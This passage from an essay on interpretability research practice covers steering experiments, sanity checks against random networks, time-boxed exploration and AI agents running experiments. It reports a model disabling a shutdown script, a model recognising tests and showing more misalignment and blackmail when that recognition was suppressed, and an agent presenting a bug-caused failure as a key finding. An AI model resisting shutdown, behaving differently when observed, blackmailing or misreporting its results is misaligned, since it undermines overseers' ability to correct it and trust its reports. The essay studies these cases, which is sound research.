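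They scored the hybrid by the share of the gap it closed, (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base). For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap on average across three sets of maths problems, with steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. For four distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, it recovered 11%. The contrast is clearest for three reasoning models that all started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, here on the MATH500 problems:

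| Reasoning model | Training | Base model correct | Hybrid correct | Reasoning model correct | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The first guess was therefore largely right for one kind of training and mostly wrong for another, which the researchers could not have learned from the word "Wait" alone. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new ways of reasoning, but they acknowledge that their steering vectors may have failed to capture what the distilled models learned. The hybrid also depends on the reasoning model at every step, so it is not a base model working by itself. But the reasoning model's timing was not enough on its own,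 because the hybrid did worse than the base model when they replaced the steering vectors with random directions of the same size.

### Behaviour that only looked like self-preservation

Some surprises have dull explanations. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had been told that the machine would shut down before it could finish them all. It could see the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

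According to Google DeepMind, the researchers began with the easiest method, reading the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The reasoning pointed to a conflict between two instructions. The model could not both finish the problems and let the machine shut down, and it sometimes put the problems first. Once the researchers added a statement that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they stopped without studying its activations.

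A strong drive for self-preservation should have persisted under a clearer instruction, so this is good evidence that the model had no such drive in this test. It is weak evidence about other models, or about situations in which a model has more to lose. Reading the reasoning also worked partly because the cause was written there explicitly, which won't always be the case.

A reassuring surprise can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind also describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to suppress that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

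### Why successes are a poor guide to the odds

These investigations share the weakness of the stories about Darwin, because researchers seldom publish when they spend a weekend on a neuron that turns out to mean nothing. Five published successes could have come from ten attempts or five hundred, so they don't show how often following surprise succeeds. Published accounts also leave out some of the failures within each project. Nanda calls his own narrative somewhat stylised, even though he included far more dead ends than most researchers do.

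The published cases also leave out the surprises that nobody followed. Betley worries that other people come very close to interesting findings and never know it. Nanda can identify the parity pattern as a missed clue only because he found the answer another way. The published cases therefore cannot show whether researchers chase too many anomalies or too few.

These cases are better evidence of what following a surprise can achieve than of how often it succeeds. One case is enough to show that an odd result can expose a false assumption, as the failed linear probes did with the assumption about black and white. In each case, researchers could also test their first idea quickly, by training a simple probe, asking a model more questions, letting it continue from one word or adding a sentence to its instructions. That may be why the projects succeeded, or quick projects may just be more likely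 to be published. To find out which, someone would have to record surprises as they happen and count their outcomes, as Dunbar did in the biology laboratories. Researchers who keep the document of highlights that Nanda recommends already have half of the data and would only need to note how each entry turned out.

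## How can a researcher avoid false leads and aimless wandering?

Nanda tells researchers to pursue surprises, but he also warns that the more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be false. This advice is consistent, because a surprise can be worth checking before there is enough evidence to believe it.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher about to make a plot thinks there is a 90% chance that an ordinary account of the model is right, an 8% chance that the code has a bug and a 2% chance that the model contains some new structure. The plot then shows something odd, which had a 1% chance of appearing under the ordinary account, 30% with a bug and 60% with new structure. Multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the odd result under it gives 0.009, 0.024 and 0.012. Dividing each product by their total, 0.045, gives new probabilities of about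 20%, 53% and 27%. The researcher then runs a check that would catch 90% of bugs, and it finds none. This cuts the product for a bug from 0.024 to 0.0024, and dividing by the new total lowers the probability of a bug to about 10% and raises that of new structure to about 51%.

| Explanation | Before the plot | After the plot | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 90% | 20% | 38% |
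| Bug | 8% | 53% | 10% |
| New structure | 2% | 27% | 51% |

The odd plot makes new structure about thirteen times more likely than before, so the researcher is right to be interested. But a bug is still twice as likely as new structure. If an hour of checking finds no bug, the probability of new structure rises from 27% to 51%. That hour is worth spending to avoid a month of building on a bug.

A second, equally thorough and independent search for bugs would raise the probability of new structure only to 56%, because the main alternative by then is that the oddity arose by chance. Repeating the experiment on fresh data would help more. If the ordinary account is right, the same oddity has only a 1% chance of reappearing, whereas a bug or a real structure would almost certainly produce it again. If it does reappear, the probability of new structure rises to about 83%.

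Exciting results end up less probable in this calculation because they usually start from a lower probability. If the researcher had initially given new structure a 0.2% chance and the ordinary account 91.8%, the same plot would have raised the probability of new structure to 3.5%, and the clean check would have raised it to only 9%.

The 1% figure also holds only if the researcher looked at one plot. Nanda recommends making a new plot every few minutes where possible. Someone who looks at 100 plots has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one oddity of this kind by luck. Fast exploration produces false surprises as well as real ones, which is another reason to repeat an odd result before explaining it.

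### Convincing structure in random networks

Interpretability researchers can easily check a finding by repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

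The researchers applied the same suspicion to probes. They trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They used 1,000 sentences and scored each probe only on sentences it had not seen in training. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. If *k* of the random copies do at least as well as the trained model, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/101, so the trained model passes the usual 5% threshold only if at most four random copies match or beat it.

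Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A researcher who had compared the probes only with guessing could have reported that BERT represents sentiment in every layer.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A word like "awful" conveys a lot about sentiment by itself, and a random network preserves much of that information, so the comparison measures what training added. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. A third tested whether a probe on a small model called Pythia-160M could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by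 the end. The trained layers did better than the random ones, most clearly in the final layers. The model had learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had another language model explain what each feature responds to, then tested whether it could use the explanation to recognise where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The scores fell close to chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, which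 left nothing consistent to explain.

Features from random models tended to respond to one word or a handful, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. So Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Their result is a reason to be careful with the score, which is high for any feature that is easy to describe, including one that only detects a particular word.

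Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders with some components frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs they tried accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

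A surprised researcher should check early whether the result depends on anything the model learned, by repeating the experiment on a copy of the model with random weights. Li and colleagues made this comparison for their probes in the Othello study. The comparison can't catch a bug that affects the two networks differently or a prompt that the trained model misinterprets.

### Limits on exploration

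A surprise can pass all these checks and still not lead to anything useful. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda says that an objective test helps to show an insight is true, but that a true insight isn't necessarily useful. His team learned this from working on sparse autoencoders. In early 2024 they spent six months trying to reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, and their metrics improved, but he doesn't think he learned much in that time about whether the technique was useful.

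In the post that accompanied the talk, the Google DeepMind team says it now tries to keep curiosity from going astray by starting in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable for several reasons and not just on one theory of how the work might help. It advises other researchers to do the same. Examples include how reasoning models work through problems, and cases of real models deceiving people or cheating on tasks. A surprise in such a setting is more likely to matter. This is close to Merton's requirement that an observation be strategic, except that the researcher applies it before observing anything.

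The team generally avoids toy models and very small language models, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable systems, and it holds projects that use them to a higher standard. The Othello network would have been a doubtful place to start under this rule, although the post cites the discovery made there as an example of what interpretability is good at.

The next safeguard is a time-box, a limit on exploration that the researcher sets in advance. Within it, researchers can follow their curiosity without worrying about usefulness, though the team suggests pausing every few days to ask what the big idea is and whether they are in a rabbit hole. The limits come in different sizes:

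- After two hours without learning anything, Nanda advises changing approach.
- Within two weeks, the team aims to have a good signal about whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no signs of life.
- A researcher who wants to continue without having found a proxy task can extend the time-box once, with a new limit.

Two weeks is the team's own aim, and Google DeepMind says the right length depends on how long experiments take and how many people are involved. It considers it more important to set the date beforehand and then actually stop to take stock, preferably with someone outside the project. An outsider helps because a researcher who has spent two weeks on a puzzle is badly placed to judge whether it was worth solving.

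At the end of the time-box, the researcher looks for a proxy task that would show the insight is real. The task can be as simple as predicting how a certain change to the model will affect it. The researcher can choose the task after the discovery, but the team doesn't want the evidence to consist only of interpretability concepts. For example, a feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence, and it would be better to show that adding a direction derived from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

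For example, in one project the team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts when they came across features that seemed to be active when a model knew about a person or thing, and others that seemed to be active when it didn't. To test this, they strengthened the features. Strengthening the first kind made the model invent answers where it would have admitted ignorance, while strengthening the second made it say it didn't know the answers to easy questions. Many crude interventions could make a model say "I don't know", so that effect alone proves little. It is more convincing here because the researchers hadn't used refusals to find the features.

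A proxy task also needs a North Star, the larger goal the project serves, because researchers can do well on a task that no longer measures anything important. For example, a lie detector that only recognises a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly designed test but miss every model that lies more carefully.

The Google DeepMind team reports that even very open-ended work was much less productive before the team had a goal, or "North Star", in mind. It read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, a large collection in which anything the model learned at that stage ought to show up somewhere. The team tried two goals: finding strange behaviour, and finding out whether this kind of training makes models aware that they are being tested. It found some awareness of testing and signs of what it calls frustration, such as the line "My trust in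 reality is fading".

That is an impression, with no comparison group, and the later reading would probably have gone better anyway because the team knew the material by then. In his talk a day later, Nanda was more positive about the undirected part, saying that cool things happen if researchers just mess around in these transcripts. The two remarks are consistent if messing around turns up oddities and a goal helps researchers decide which to keep.

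### The case for exploring longer

Jack Lindsey leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic whose exploratory work Nanda's team admires, and he is warier of objective tasks. Google DeepMind describes his approach as taking an interesting question and trying everything his team can think of until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not especially helpful along the way.

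His team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often. Making that result the target from the start would have been a mistake, because a researcher who searches for whatever produces the most blackmail may just find a way to make the model worse. The team also found several steering vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing any blackmail, so they had to keep exploring to understand the difference.

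The Assistant persona project is harder to reconcile with a two-week limit. Christina Lu led it under Lindsey's supervision. It started from a vague question, "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character a chat model plays when it talks to users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Then they noticed that the first principal component, the direction along which their data varied most, seemed to measure how much the model was behaving as the Assistant. This gave them their first objective question, which was whether holding the model at the Assistant end would make it harder to manipulate without making it less capable.

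A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended the project after a month, possibly just before its main finding. Nanda's team lets researchers continue if they see signs of progress, but these researchers might not have had any to show.

Whether a strict time limit helps depends on how early a researcher can recognize good ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one direction in ten leads to a discovery, and that each discovery becomes recognizable either within two weeks or only after eight. In 48 working weeks, a researcher who always stops at two weeks can try 24 directions. If half of the discoveries are recognizable early, this yields 24 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.2 discoveries a year, while a researcher who spends up to eight weeks on each direction makes about 0.6. If only a tenth are recognizable early, the strict researcher makes 0.24 and the patient one still makes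 about 0.6. The two policies do equally well when about a quarter of discoveries are recognizable early.

Nobody has measured that fraction for interpretability. The calculation also counts all discoveries as equal, but the slow ones, which time-boxes could cut off, may be the most important. Google DeepMind concedes that this might be true and says its own researchers disagree about it. It still favours time limits because it thinks researchers are drawn to curiosity-driven work and tend to persist too long with unproductive ideas.

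The post attributes Lindsey's success to his team's excellent research taste and its early access to new models and private data, where there is a good chance of finding something interesting. It says most readers probably have neither advantage. Access can't be the whole explanation, since Nanda's team also has private training data to read and still aims for a two-week limit. Taste may explain more, but outsiders mostly infer it from past successes, so it is hard for researchers to know in advance whether theirs is good enough to ignore the limit.

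David Bau, who runs a lab that studies the insides of AI models, defends curiosity on different grounds. His talk *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a published response to Nanda's post, compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600. The glassmakers of Murano had turned an art into a useful trade by making spectacles. After a Dutch spectacle-maker sought a patent on the spyglass in 1608, Galileo built his own and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then turned it from ships to the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

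Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. For most of history, people had only the human mind as an example of rational thought, and now they have a second one that they can take apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no practical use.

A reader called Davi objected that Galileo's curiosity was far from idle, because Galileo had been struggling with the largest scientific questions of his time and turned the telescope to the sky hoping it would shed light on them. Bau agreed. He replied that some questions are more important than others, and that he didn't mean to recommend spending every day on "idle random musings". He also edited the post to explain that Galileo already found Copernicus's theory compelling, so the moons of Jupiter bore on a question he cared about.

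Bau and Nanda's team both want curiosity to serve a larger purpose, but they disagree about which purposes qualify. For Bau, a deep question about the nature of thought is enough. Nanda's team wants a connection to making advanced AI go well, though it accepts that North Stars matter less to people whose aim is scientific understanding. It still asks those people to test their insights on objective tasks. Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons would have passed such a test, since anyone with a good enough telescope could look for them.

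### When AI agents do the exploring

AI agents can now run many of the quick experiments that Nanda recommends, so an agent, rather than a person, may be the first to examine an odd result. The research group Epoch AI has tested how well models handle that role by giving them tasks from its own work and grading the results as it would an employee's.

In one task reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This is a real case of the bug in the invented example, and the agent skipped the check. Reading a few of the empty runs would probably have been enough to make it suspect the set-up.

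Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on a later round with stronger models and found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Both weaknesses make anomalies easier to miss, because an agent that stops at its first attempt never gets a second result that might conflict with the first, and one that can't tell which findings matter may leave the strangest one out of its summary.

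Epoch's tasks weren't interpretability projects, and models are improving quickly. For now, though, a researcher who reads only an agent's summary sees only the anomalies the agent selected. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. This suggests leaving the clearly defined work to an agent, which can rerun an analysis on a hundred random networks, repeat it on fresh data and list every result that differed from a prediction written down beforehand. The researcher still needs to read some of the raw outputs, including ones the agent left out of its summary.
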